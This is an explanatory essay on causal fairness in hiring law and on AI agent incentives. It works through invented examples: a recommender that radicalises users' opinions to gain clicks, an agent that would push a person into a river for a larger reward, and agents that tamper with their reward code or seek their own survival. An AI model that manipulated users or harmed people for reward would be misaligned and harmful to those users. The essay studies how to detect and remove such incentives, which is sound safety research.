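According to the majority, a balanced workforce can be evidence that an employer didn't intend to discriminate, but it cannot excuse a test that excludes people for no good reason.

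### The law in 2026

Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must now show that "a particular employment practice" causes the disparity. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact. This focus on a particular practice fits the majority's approach in *Teal* better than the dissenters'.

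In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's guidelines on disparate-impact liability were unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, and so push them to make decisions by race. The opinion would require plaintiffs to prove that the practice they challenge caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. It would also presume that aptitude tests are job-related.

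The four plaintiffs in *Teal* could probably have met the first requirement, because the test alone had excluded them. The second would have made their case much harder. But the opinion is the executive's view of the law, not a statute or a court decision. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and that state agencies can bring them under state law.

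Under the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies would usually not act against one stage of a process if the process as a whole had no adverse impact, but a rejected candidate could still sue over that stage. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House, for review, a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines.

Compensating at a later stage has also become riskier. In July 2026 the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, so employers can no longer use them to defend actions taken after that, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026). Discarding a test is not safe either. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done best, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked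 strong evidence that it would have been liable if it had used them. An employer who copied Connecticut's process today could face claims from candidates the test excluded and from those the employer later passed over.

### Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness

Computer scientists who define fairness for algorithms often do ask what would have happened to the same person with a different race or sex. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed the best-known condition of this kind, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. Everitt and colleagues restate it for an agent's policy:

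P(D(a′) = d | record, A = a) = P(D = d | record, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, D is the decision, and the record is everything the decision-maker observes. D(a′) is the decision the person would receive if the attribute were set to a′. Setting the attribute may also change the record. The two probabilities must be equal for every decision, every record that can occur, and every pair of attribute values.

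This is a condition on the total effect, and it is stricter than requiring the average effect to be zero. If the decision rule has no random element, a person's record determines the decision, so the equation requires that changing the attribute would not change anyone's decision. A process like Connecticut's could not meet this condition merely by adjusting the number of promotions until the two groups' rates were equal.

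Path-specific fairness applies the same idea only to the causal paths from the attribute to the decision that someone has judged unfair. The decision must stay the same when the attribute changes along those paths alone. Suppose the attribute A affects the decision D both directly and through a test score M. Fairness along the direct path requires D(a′, M(a)) = D(a), and fairness along the path through the test requires D(a, M(a′)) = D(a).

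A rule can satisfy counterfactual fairness and violate path-specific fairness when two paths offset each other in every individual. Suppose (with invented figures) that a badly designed test costs each member of a group 7 points, so that

M = 70 − 7A + U

where A is 1 for members of the group and U is whatever else affects a candidate's score. The employer knows this, adds 7 points to the score of every member, and promotes anyone whose adjusted score is at least 65. The adjusted score is M + 7A = 70 + U, which doesn't depend on A, so everyone receives the decision that they would have received as a member of the other group. (The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to adjust test scores by race in this way.)

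The table shows what happens to two candidates if A changes from 0 to 1 along only some of the paths, with the adjusted scores in brackets.

| A changes along | Candidate with U = 0 | Candidate with U = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither path | promoted (70) | rejected (62) |
| The test only | rejected (63) | rejected (55) |
| The bonus only | promoted (77) | promoted (69) |
| Both paths | promoted (70) | rejected (62) |

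The path through the test would deny the first candidate a promotion, and the bonus would by itself give the second candidate one. The rule therefore violates path-specific fairness whether we consider the test or the bonus the unfair path. The two effects on the adjusted score are +7 and −7 with no interaction, like the two effects of the pill.

The bonus also has to offset the test's effect on each person. If the test lowered the scores of half the group by 14 points and didn't affect the other half, a bonus of 7 points would still equalise the average scores, but the rule would fail both standards, since some members would lose a promotion because of their group and others would gain one.

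### Which standard is better?

One reason to measure discrimination by the total effect is that people have to live with the decision, whichever paths led to it. A candidate who would have had the same result as a member of any other group has no obvious personal complaint. Using the total effect also avoids a dispute over which paths are legitimate, where it is easy to excuse too much. For example, lacking a qualification may look like a neutral reason to reject someone even though earlier discrimination kept her from obtaining it.

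But the total-effect standard also forbids many practices that most people accept. A fire service that tests whether applicants can carry a heavy hose will reject more women than men, because sex affects strength. Counterfactual fairness would require the service to drop the test or adjust the results by sex, however important strength is to the job. A path-specific standard can allow the effect of sex through strength and forbid its effect through any other path, much as Title VII allows requirements that an employer can justify.

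Measuring fairness by path also reveals a problem that an offset hides. If someone removes the compensating path, the effect of the other path reappears in full. In the *Teal* figures, if both groups had been selected at the white rate after the test, the Black promotion rate would have fallen from 22.9 to 9.2 per cent, below the white rate of 13.5 per cent. An employer who had checked only the overall promotion rates would have had no warning. This risk matters in 2026 because employers have new legal reasons to give up compensating programmes and are under less federal pressure to justify their tests.

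The path-specific standard requires someone to draw the causal graph, decide which paths are unfair, and accept the untestable assumptions that come with nested counterfactuals. Counterfactual fairness does not mix two worlds in one expression, but it requires knowing what a particular person's record would have been with a different attribute, which is also impossible to observe. The path-specific question is more useful for finding out what is wrong with a selection process, because the answer identifies the part that needs repair.

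### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues ask when a system trained only to be accurate will treat people unfairly. In their example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' university grades and bases its admissions decisions partly on the predictions. The university gives the model each applicant's high school and gender but not their race. Race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their university grade, while gender affects none of these.

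The prediction is the decision in a causal influence diagram, and its accuracy is the utility. The school affects the grade through education, so an accurate predictor has to use it. A change of race could change the school and thereby the prediction. The model therefore has a response incentive on race, meaning that every optimal policy makes the prediction depend on race, even though race is not an input. Gender is an input, but it carries no information about the grade, so the graphical test removes the arrow from gender to the prediction and rules out a response incentive on gender.

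In an invented example, three quarters of applicants belong to group A and one quarter to group B. In group A, 70 per cent attend strong schools, compared with 30 per cent in group B, and the rest attend weak schools. Three quarters of students from strong schools get good grades, as do one quarter of those from weak schools. The actual rates of good grades are therefore 60 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B. The model predicts either "good" or "poor" and scores a point for each correct prediction.

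| Inputs | Accuracy of the best policy | Predicted "good" in group A | Predicted "good" in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and gender | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| Gender only | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Gender and race | 60% | 100% | 0% |

With the school as an input, the only optimal policy is to predict "good" for applicants from strong schools and "poor" for the rest. If belonging to group B never leads anyone to a better school, 40 per cent of applicants would attend a strong school as members of group A and a weak one as members of group B, so the policy's prediction for them would change with their race.

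Everitt and colleagues prove that this connection holds in any model with a single decision. All optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on it. One direction is immediate, because a policy that doesn't respond to race is counterfactually fair. So if all optimal policies are unfair, they all respond to race.

For the other half, suppose that some optimal policy is fair. If it is deterministic, changing race never changes its decision, so it doesn't respond to race and there is no response incentive. If it chooses at random, fairness ensures that two records that differ only because of race have the same set of possible decisions. Each of those decisions must be optimal for the given record, or the policy could do better by avoiding it. A policy that always picks whichever of them comes first on a fixed list is therefore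 also optimal, and it doesn't respond to race.

The theorem makes a finer distinction than the test Kusner and colleagues proposed, under which a decision can be counterfactually unfair only if some causal path leads from the attribute to the decision. Here such a path exists for both race and gender, so a badly trained model could discriminate by either. But only discrimination by race would make the predictions more accurate. A model trained on a small sample might still pick up an accidental correlation with gender, since the theorem covers only optimal policies.

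Whether the predictor discriminates by race under a path-specific standard depends on which paths count as unfair. Race has no direct effect on the prediction, so the predictor satisfies a standard that forbids only the direct path, but it fails one that forbids the path through the school. Under the first standard, the predictor is fair by path but unfair in total, the opposite of the test with the bonus.

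Everitt and colleagues propose removing the school from the model's inputs. No path then leads from race to the prediction, and no response incentive remains on race or gender. In the invented example, the model's best remaining strategy is to predict "good" for everyone, which lowers its accuracy from 75 to 55 per cent.

Removing the school from the model's inputs also creates a new risk, because race becomes useful for prediction. When the school was an input, adding an applicant's race would not have improved the predictions, because race is related to grades only through the school. Without the school, a model that used race would predict "poor" for everyone in group B, which is worse for that group than the original model. Everitt and colleagues warn that the same could happen even if race is not an input, if one of the remaining inputs is unexpectedly correlated with it, as a postcode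 might be.

### Unfairness that training introduces

In the first row of the table, the groups' predictions differ by 40 percentage points, but their actual grades differ by only 20. The model doubles the disparity because it has to predict one of two outcomes. If it gave each applicant a probability instead, the average predictions would be 60 and 40 per cent, the same as the actual rates. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "introduced unfairness" for disparities that a model adds to those already in the outcomes it learns to predict.

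A model that predicts probabilities can also introduce unfairness, for example when causal paths oppose each other. Suppose the university now offers tutoring only to members of group B, which raises their chance of a good grade by 20 percentage points whichever school they come from. Race then has a direct effect of +20 points on grades and an indirect effect of −20 points through the school. In each group, 60 per cent get good grades, and the total effect is zero.

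If the model's only input is the school, it estimates from the combined data that 77.5 per cent of students from strong schools and 33.75 per cent of students from weak ones get good grades. Its average prediction is about 64 per cent for group A and 47 per cent for group B. The two groups actually get good grades at the same rate, but the predictions differ by more than 17 points because the model's input captures the path that lowers group B's grades and omits the path that offsets it.

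Ashurst and colleagues show that, with a suitable measure of accuracy, giving the model the protected attribute removes the incentive to introduce such a gap. In this example, a model given both race and school would predict 60 per cent on average for each group. Withholding race from a model can therefore create a disparity, even though many people would regard it as the obvious precaution.

Even the model that uses race is fair only on average. For a student who would attend a strong school in group A but a weak one in group B, it predicts a 75 per cent chance of a good grade in group A and 45 per cent in group B. For a student who would attend a strong school in either group, it predicts 75 per cent in group A and 95 per cent in group B. The model is accurate for both students, but it violates counterfactual fairness because race affects each student's chance of a good grade.

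## The content recommender: when a system has an incentive to change its users

An accurate grade predictor has to let race influence its predictions. With a system that chooses posts for a social media feed, the concern is instead that its decisions will influence its users. A recommender rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding posts that a user likes or by changing what the user likes.

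The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, changes the state of the world to get more reward, and "the state of the world in this case is your brain" (quoted in Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*). For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong emotions could raise the click rate.

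### Posts, opinions and clicks

Everitt and colleagues draw the example as a causal influence diagram. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. The system has only a model of the user's original opinions. The original opinions and the posts together determine the user's influenced opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions, so the posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions.

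The following figures are invented. The system shows each user either calm posts (D = 0) or provocative ones (D = 1), and the user ends up with either moderate opinions (O = 0) or extreme ones (O = 1). Opinions are extreme in 10 per cent of users after calm posts and in 60 per cent after provocative ones. The number of clicks is

U = 3 − D + 4O

Provocative posts put people off, which costs one click, but a user with extreme opinions clicks four more times on anything.

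| | Opinions as after calm posts | Opinions as after provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Provocative posts | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The best policy is to show provocative posts, which get 4.4 clicks, compared with 3.4 for calm posts. The direct effect of provocative posts is −1 and their indirect effect is +2, with no interaction. If posts couldn't change anyone's opinions, calm posts would get more clicks.

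### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues define an incentive that captures this use of a variable. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable W if, for every optimal policy π*,

E[U(D, W(d)) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

Both averages assume that the agent follows π*. The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility, given what it observes. On the left, the agent makes the same decision D, but W takes the value it would have had under an alternative decision d. The two sides differ if the agent's influence on W affects its utility.

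In the example, the optimal policy shows provocative posts and the alternative is to show calm ones. The left-hand side (2.4) differs from the right-hand side (4.4), so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The difference of −2 is the natural indirect effect, through opinions, of switching from provocative to calm posts. The definition requires such an effect under every optimal policy, so there is no incentive if even one optimal policy lacks it.

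The definition is meant to make an older idea precise. AI safety researchers have long suspected that advanced systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same means to those goals, such as computing power or their own survival. Carey treats these "convergent instrumental goals" as instrumental control incentives that we may not want a system to have.

Decision analysts already had a related concept, the value of control. An agent has positive value of control over a variable if it would gain by setting that variable however it liked, even if it has no means of doing so. The recommender would gain by choosing a user's original opinions, but no post can change what somebody thought before seeing it. Carey and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that by this standard a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once. The instrumental control incentive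 includes only influence that the agent can exert.

### What the graph can rule out

A causal influence diagram is compatible with an instrumental control incentive on W if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through W to a utility node.

The first half shows that without a directed path from D through W to the utility, there is no incentive, whatever the equations are. If that path is missing, then either no directed path leads from D to W or none leads from W to the utility. In the first case, the decision can't affect W, so W(d) equals W for every d. In the second, changing W doesn't change the utility. Either way, the two sides of the definition are equal.

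The second half shows that wherever the path exists, some choice of equations produces the incentive. Let D be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The utility then equals D, so the only optimal policy is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If W instead took the value it would have had under D = 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0.

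In the recommender's graph, only the influenced opinions and the clicks themselves lie on a path of this kind. The graph therefore rules out an incentive to control the original opinions, but for the influenced opinions it only shows that an incentive is possible. Suppose that calm posts get 5 clicks from each user, while provocative posts get 2 from each moderate user and 3 from each extreme one. The graph has the same arrows, but there is no incentive to control opinions, because the best policy is to show calm posts, which get 5 clicks whatever the user's opinions are.

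It is an open question how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. Carey suggests that a proof might resemble the results on faithfulness, where exact cancellations have probability zero. The last example fits this, because the incentive is absent only if calm posts get exactly as many clicks from extreme users as from moderate ones. If extreme users clicked 5.1 times instead of 5, calm posts would get 5.01 clicks on average, but 5.06 if users had the opinions they would have after provocative posts. That difference would create a tiny incentive.

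The graph also can't show how strong an incentive is, and someone has to know the graph to use it. Everitt and colleagues think knowing the graph is less of a problem here than elsewhere in causal inference, because designers often determine the causal relationships themselves when they choose a system's inputs and objective.

A correct finding that a system has no incentive to control a variable can still be misleading if that variable has a proxy. Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that an incentive to control one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control its proxy. For example, if clicks depended on a user's mood but not on her opinions, a recommender might still show posts that change both.

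### Intent

A system can have an instrumental control incentive on opinions without choosing its posts because of their effect on opinions. Suppose people like provocative posts for their own sake, so that U = 3 + D + 4O. Provocative posts now get 6.4 clicks and calm ones 3.4. If opinions stayed as they would be after calm posts, provocative posts would get 4.4 clicks instead of 6.4, so the incentive is still present. But 4.4 is more than 3.4, so the system would show provocative posts even if they never changed anyone's mind.

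Definitions of intent try to exclude such cases. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one in 2018, and Ward and colleagues developed the idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Carey restates their condition as follows. An agent that chooses policy π* over a worse policy π′ intends to influence W if W belongs to a set of variables Z for which

E[U(D, Z(π*))] under π′ ≥ E[U] under π*

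and no smaller set within Z would do. Z(π*) stands for the values that the variables in Z would take under π*. The condition says that if the agent could have the effect on Z for free, the worse policy would serve it at least as well.

In the original example, showing calm posts to users with the opinions that provocative posts produce would get 5.4 clicks, more than the 4.4 the optimal policy gets. The recommender therefore intends to influence opinions. When people like provocative posts for their own sake, the same combination still gets 5.4 clicks, but the optimal policy gets 6.4, so the recommender does not intend to influence opinions.

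Carey calls this additive intent, because it gives the worse policy an effect that it lacks, and proposes a counterpart that takes the effect away from the better policy. There is subtractive intent if

E[U(D, Z(π′))] under π* ≤ E[U] under π′

with Z again as small as possible. In the original example, provocative posts without their effect on opinions get 2.4 clicks, fewer than the 3.4 of calm posts, so the recommender has this kind of intent too.

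If posts and opinions don't interact, the two tests for intent to influence opinions always agree, because both depend on whether the worse policy has the better direct effect. If they do interact, the tests can disagree. Suppose calm posts get 3 clicks from everybody, while provocative posts get 2 from moderate users and 6 from extreme ones. The best policy again shows provocative posts, which get 4.4 clicks on average. Without the change in opinions they would get only 2.4, fewer than calm posts, so there is subtractive intent. There is no additive intent, because calm posts would still get only 3 clicks if users became just as extreme without seeing provocative posts. Here the subtractive test seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "intent", because the recommender makes users extreme so that they click more on provocative posts.

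Subtractive intent is also closer to the instrumental control incentive. Both definitions start with an optimal policy and replace its effect on W with the effect of another decision or policy. The incentive requires only that this replacement change the utility, while subtractive intent requires the utility to fall to that of the worse policy or lower.

Intent also depends on what the agent believes, so Carey evaluates it in a model of those beliefs. A recommender that wrongly believed its posts were persuasive could intend to change opinions without being able to, but an incentive in a model of the real world requires a real effect. Both kinds of intent still have the same graphical criterion as the incentive, and nearly the same proof works. Ward and colleagues were the first to prove such a criterion for any version of intent.

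### Influence as a side effect

Now suppose that extreme opinions have no effect on clicks, so that U = 3 + D. Provocative posts still make opinions extreme, but no path leads from opinions to utility, so the system can have neither an instrumental control incentive over opinions nor an intent to change them. It still shows provocative posts, and the share of users with extreme opinions rises from 10 to 60 per cent, as before.

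Carey's impact incentive covers this kind of influence. It compares an optimal policy with a baseline policy π′, such as showing only calm posts, and needs a measure of distance between values of W. There is an impact incentive on W if, under every optimal policy, W is further than some threshold c from its value under the baseline in at least one state of the background factors. In the example, such a state is any user whose opinions become extreme only after provocative posts. (Carey's printed definition limits W to variables that the decision can't affect. This must be a slip, since the theorem that follows requires the decision to affect W.)

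The graphical criterion is weaker than for the other two concepts. The decision must have directed paths to W and to a utility node, but W doesn't have to lie on the path to utility. If the decision can't affect W, no policy changes W. If the decision can't affect utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so the system doesn't need to depart from the baseline. When both paths exist, we can again let every variable on them copy the decision. The optimal policy then sets W to 1, while a baseline that always chooses D = 0 leaves W at 0.

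The table compares four versions of the recommender. In all four, the best policy is to show provocative posts, and the baseline policy is to show calm ones.

| Clicks | Instrumental control incentive on opinions | Intent to influence opinions | Impact incentive on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − D + 4O | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 + D + 4O | yes | no | yes |
| 3 + 5D − 4O | yes | no | yes |
| 3 + D | no | no | yes |

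In the third version, users with extreme opinions click less. Provocative posts get 5.6 clicks and would get 7.6 if they didn't change opinions, so the system loses 2 clicks by changing its users. It still has an instrumental control incentive, because the definition requires only that the two sides differ, regardless of which is larger. In ordinary language, the system has an incentive not to change opinions, but it changes them anyway because the direct gain from provocative posts is larger than this loss.

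The impact incentive depends on the baseline. If showing provocative posts were the baseline, none of the four systems would have an impact incentive. A designer can use the impact incentive to check whether users will change, but needs one of the other two concepts to check whether the system would lose anything by leaving them alone. A penalty for moving opinions away from a baseline reduces the impact, but, as Carey notes, it also makes utility depend on opinions and so gives the system a reason to control them.

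### Testing the definitions on the copy circuit

The copy circuit separates the three concepts in another way. Let the agent's decision D be the switch, the relay be W = D, and the utility be U = D XOR W. Neither Carey nor Everitt and colleagues discuss this case, so the calculation below is not theirs.

The utility is always 0, so every policy is optimal. To test for an instrumental control incentive on W, we need the expected utility when D follows the policy but the relay takes the value it would have had under an alternative d.

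| Policy | Relay as under d = 0 | Relay as under d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always D = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always D = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For each policy, there is at least one alternative d that would make the utility differ from 0. But no single d does this for every policy, because the utility stays at 0 when d = 0 and the policy always chooses 0, or when d = 1 and the policy always chooses 1. The result therefore depends on whether d may vary with the policy.

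The 2020 definition by Carey and colleagues requires that, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d changes the expected utility. The choice of d can depend on the policy, so the incentive is present. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a set of tutorial slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), words the condition in the same way. The formulas in Everitt and colleagues (2021) and in Carey's thesis contain d without explaining how to choose it. If a single d has to work for every optimal policy, the incentive is absent.

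Neither intent nor an impact incentive applies to the circuit on any reading, because all policies are equally good. Intent requires the agent to have rejected a worse policy, and none exists. An impact incentive requires every optimal policy to depart from the baseline, but any baseline is itself optimal.

Under the 2020 definition, therefore, an agent can have an incentive to control W even though it has nothing to gain from any choice. This makes it a problem to read the incentive as a motive. An agent that maximises utility acts on the total effect of its decision, but the definition depends on a natural indirect effect, and the copy circuit has a natural indirect effect without a total effect. The circuit does have value of control, because the agent could raise its utility from 0 to 1 if it could set the relay separately from the switch. Everitt and colleagues explain the incentive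 by asking whether it would matter if the agent could choose its influence on W independently of its other effects. In the copy circuit it would matter, but the agent has no such choice.

Requiring the same d for all optimal policies seems the better definition. If d is an optimal decision given the observations, then some optimal policy chooses it, and the two sides of the formula are equal for that policy. An incentive can therefore exist only if a worse decision is available, which is a minimal requirement for a motive.

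On this reading, which uses a fixed d, Carey's claim that a variable with an instrumental control incentive always has an impact incentive also holds, at least when the variables have finitely many values. This is because a policy that always chooses d can serve as the baseline. If some optimal policy always left W at its value under d, replacing W by W(d) would not change that policy's utility, so there would be no instrumental control incentive. On the 2020 reading, the copy circuit is a counterexample to the claim. The graphical criterion is the same on both readings, because the example in the second half of its proof has only one optimal policy.

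Fixing d removes the incentive in the copy circuit but not in a slightly altered one. Suppose the relay copies wrongly in 10 per cent of cases when the switch is off and in 11 per cent when it is on (invented rates). The expected utility is 0.10 for D = 0 and 0.11 for D = 1, so only D = 1 is optimal. If the relay behaved as it would have under D = 0, the utility of D = 1 would be 0.90. The indirect effect is 0.79, although the two settings differ in expected utility by only 0.01. The size of the effect through W is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent's decision affects its expected utility.

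In this circuit, there is additive intent to influence the relay, because D = 0 would earn 0.89 if the relay stayed as it is under D = 1. There is no subtractive intent, because removing the effect on the relay would improve the optimal policy rather than worsen it.

### More than one decision

The definitions so far assume a single decision, but a real recommender shows many posts in succession, and its incentive at one moment can depend on what it will do later. For example, making a user angry today may help the recommender only if tomorrow's posts exploit the anger.

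Carey uses a combination lock that opens at 9, 9 to explain the difficulty. The agent chooses one digit and then the other, and gets a reward of 1 if the lock opens. If the first digit is 9, there is an instrumental control incentive on the second, because only a 9 will open the lock. If the first digit is 8, there is no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

To say whether an incentive exists at one decision, we therefore have to specify which policies the agent might follow at the others. Carey distinguishes four versions. The incentive may exist under all policies, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy of any kind. Each version implies the next. In the lock example, the second digit has the incentive under all optimal policies but not under all policies.

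The graphical criterion can still rule out the incentive in all four versions. We treat the other decisions as ordinary variables and look for a path from the remaining decision through W to utility. If no such path exists, no policy at the other decisions can create the incentive.

The analysis of several agents is less complete. If a system's surroundings include another agent, that agent's goals limit how it will behave, which may rule out an incentive that the graph alone would allow. But Carey warns that if the other agent can observe the system's policy and respond to it, there can be paths of influence that the original graph doesn't show. For example, a user who learns that a feed is trying to provoke her might behave differently just because she knows this.

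### Redrawing the recommender

Whether an incentive exists can also depend on how we draw the graph. Everitt and colleagues give a simple example in which D is 0 or 1 and X = D. If U = X + D, there is an instrumental control incentive on X, because the optimal choice D = 1 gives U = 2, but U would be only 1 if X were 0. If U = 2D, there is no arrow from X to U and no incentive. The two models produce the same values of D, X and U under every policy, but at most one of them describes the real system. We could find out which by running an experiment that sets X independently of D.

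Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example that is harder to resolve, because both graphs correctly describe the same system. The example uses Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method. The system learns a function q(s, d), which estimates the reward it can expect from decision d in state s, and then makes the decision with the highest estimate.

The obvious graph treats the whole system as the agent and the reward as its utility. The decision affects the next state, and the next state affects the reward, so there can be an instrumental control incentive on the next state. The other graph treats only the part that looks up the highest value of q as the agent. Its utility is the estimate q(s, d), which depends on the current state and the decision. The decision still changes the next state, but the next state doesn't affect the estimate, so there is no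 instrumental control incentive on it and, by the same criterion, no intent to change it. There is still an impact incentive, and the change in the next state counts as a side effect.

In the original version of the recommender, a well-trained q would be 3.4 for calm posts and 4.4 for provocative ones. The part that picks the larger number doesn't need to represent opinions, but the 4.4 includes 2 clicks that the system gets only because provocative posts change people's opinions. Carey makes the general point that a harmful influence may be finely tuned to the objective even though the second graph contains no incentive for it.

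This is a strong objection to treating the absence of an instrumental control incentive as evidence of safety, because a developer could remove the incentive on paper without changing the system. Adding the learned function to the graph as a second agent whose goal is to predict the reward accurately doesn't bring the incentive back.

One response is to find a system's decisions by experiment instead of choosing them when drawing the graph. The slides by Carey and colleagues describe such a procedure, from Zachary Kenton and colleagues. It rests on the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose that provocative posts in the recommender stopped changing opinions and the system retrained on the new clicks. Its estimate for provocative posts would fall from 4.4 to 2.4, and it would switch to calm ones. Its choice of posts therefore depends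 on their effect on opinions.

If q were frozen, the system would still show provocative posts. The adaptation comes from training, which the second graph leaves out, so the first graph seems to better describe a recommender that keeps learning from its users. Carey cautions that the experimental approach doesn't remove the problem entirely, because its results still depend on which parts of a system the analyst treats as mechanisms and which as ordinary variables.

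## Training objectives that leave out one causal path

The recommender in the previous section gained clicks by making its users' opinions more extreme. Its designers could subtract points for extreme opinions, but they would first have to decide how good or bad each opinion is. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes avoiding that judgement by giving the system credit for the clicks its posts get directly, but not for the clicks they get by changing opinions.

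### How the objective works

In the first version of the invented example, a user's clicks were U = 3 − D + 4O. Provocative posts (D = 1) left 60 per cent of users with extreme opinions (O = 1), and calm posts left 10 per cent. A designer can build a path-specific objective for this system in three steps:

1. Choose the variable that the system should not use as a means to its goal, here the user's opinions.
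2. Choose a baseline decision, here calm posts, and work out what value the variable would take under it.
3. Score every decision as if the variable had that baseline value, and train the system to maximise the score.

Calm posts score 3.4, as before, and provocative posts now score 2.4 instead of 4.4, so the system shows calm posts.

Here d is a decision, b is the baseline decision, O(d) is the opinions that result from d, and U is the system's score. An ordinary system maximises the average of U(d, O(d)), while this one maximises the average of U(d, O(b)). Subtracting U(b, O(b)), which does not depend on d, from U(d, O(b)) gives the natural direct effect of switching from b to d, so this system maximises a direct effect instead of a total one. No path leads from its decision through opinions to its score, so it has no instrumental control incentive on opinions.

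The choice of baseline matters only when posts and opinions interact. Otherwise, changing the baseline shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose again that calm posts get 3 clicks from everybody, while provocative posts get 2 from moderate users and 6 from extreme ones. With calm posts as the baseline, provocative posts score 2.4, which is less than the 3 for calm posts, so the system avoids them. If provocative posts are the baseline, they score 4.4 and the system shows them.

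Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend taking the baseline from a policy that the designer trusts. If nobody can simulate such a policy, the designer can use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its current value. The baseline must not depend on the agent's decision or on anything the decision affects, because the incentive would return.

Another example shows that the agent ignores its own influence on the variable but still responds to the variable's value. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. If the objective holds the person's position at its current value, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. But if the person has already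 fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

The method is meant for variables that Farquhar and colleagues call delicate, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. A person's political views are delicate because there may be no acceptable way to rank them. The market price of an asset can be delicate because manipulating it may be illegal. The code that computes an agent's reward is delicate because, once altered, it might no longer penalize the agent for altering it. Several earlier proposals are special cases of the method, including one by Everitt and colleagues to score a recommender with a frozen model of each user's original preferences.

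Over several time steps, no experiment can measure the path-specific effect. For example, a recommender's posts affect which users come back, and which users come back affects later clicks both directly and through the opinions those users form. Calculating the objective requires the actual set of returning users for the direct route and the baseline set for the route through opinions, but both can't occur at once. Designers have to calculate the effect in a simulation or approximate it. Natural effects in medicine have the same problem, which is called the cross-world problem.

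### What the objective leaves in place

A system can still change users' opinions after the incentive to do so is removed. If people like provocative posts for their own sake, as in the version with U = 3 + D + 4O, the system still shows those posts when its training objective holds opinions at the baseline, and 60 per cent of its users become extreme.

The objective can even make matters worse. Suppose that extreme users click less, so that U = 3 + D − 4O. An ordinary system gets 2.6 clicks from calm posts and 1.6 from provocative ones, so it shows calm posts. With opinions held at the baseline, provocative posts score 3.6, and the system switches to them. The designer removed the path that had kept the system from pushing users toward extreme opinions.

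Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut under any amount of random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live with influences from many directions. But they note that this could fail if the posts that most interest a user, given her present views, happen to be the ones that would radicalise her. It is hard to prove that a variable is stable, though one counterexample is enough to show that it isn't.

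### Cats and pandas

Koen Holtman, who has developed similar designs under the name "counterfactual planning", works through a small case in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*. A system chooses five posts, each with a link to the next. A user clicks on a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first link to a panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it changes her opinion of pandas, and she then clicks on every further panda link. If she leaves at the first link she doesn't click, the expected numbers of clicks are:

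Cats: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

Pandas: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

Pandas, if opinions did not change: 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

An ordinary system shows pandas. A system with the path-specific objective scores pandas at 0.66 and cats at 0.97, so it shows cats and gets less than half of the clicks it could have had. Holtman describes this as a type of myopia that makes the system do too little to change the user's mind, judged by the number of clicks.

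If we assume that liking pandas doesn't affect clicks on cat posts, the gain from switching to pandas comes entirely from the mediated interaction. The total effect of the switch is +1.03. The natural direct effect is −0.31, and the natural indirect effect is zero because coming to like pandas adds no clicks if all the later posts are about cats. The remaining 1.34 is the mediated interaction. Holding opinions at the baseline removes both the interaction and any indirect effect.

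The side effects remain here too. If the first panda link had a 60 per cent chance of a click (an invented figure), pandas would score 1.38 even with opinions held fixed. The system would then show pandas and change the opinions of 60 per cent of users. Holtman points out that if every available post changes people's opinions, no method of choosing among the posts can prevent that change.

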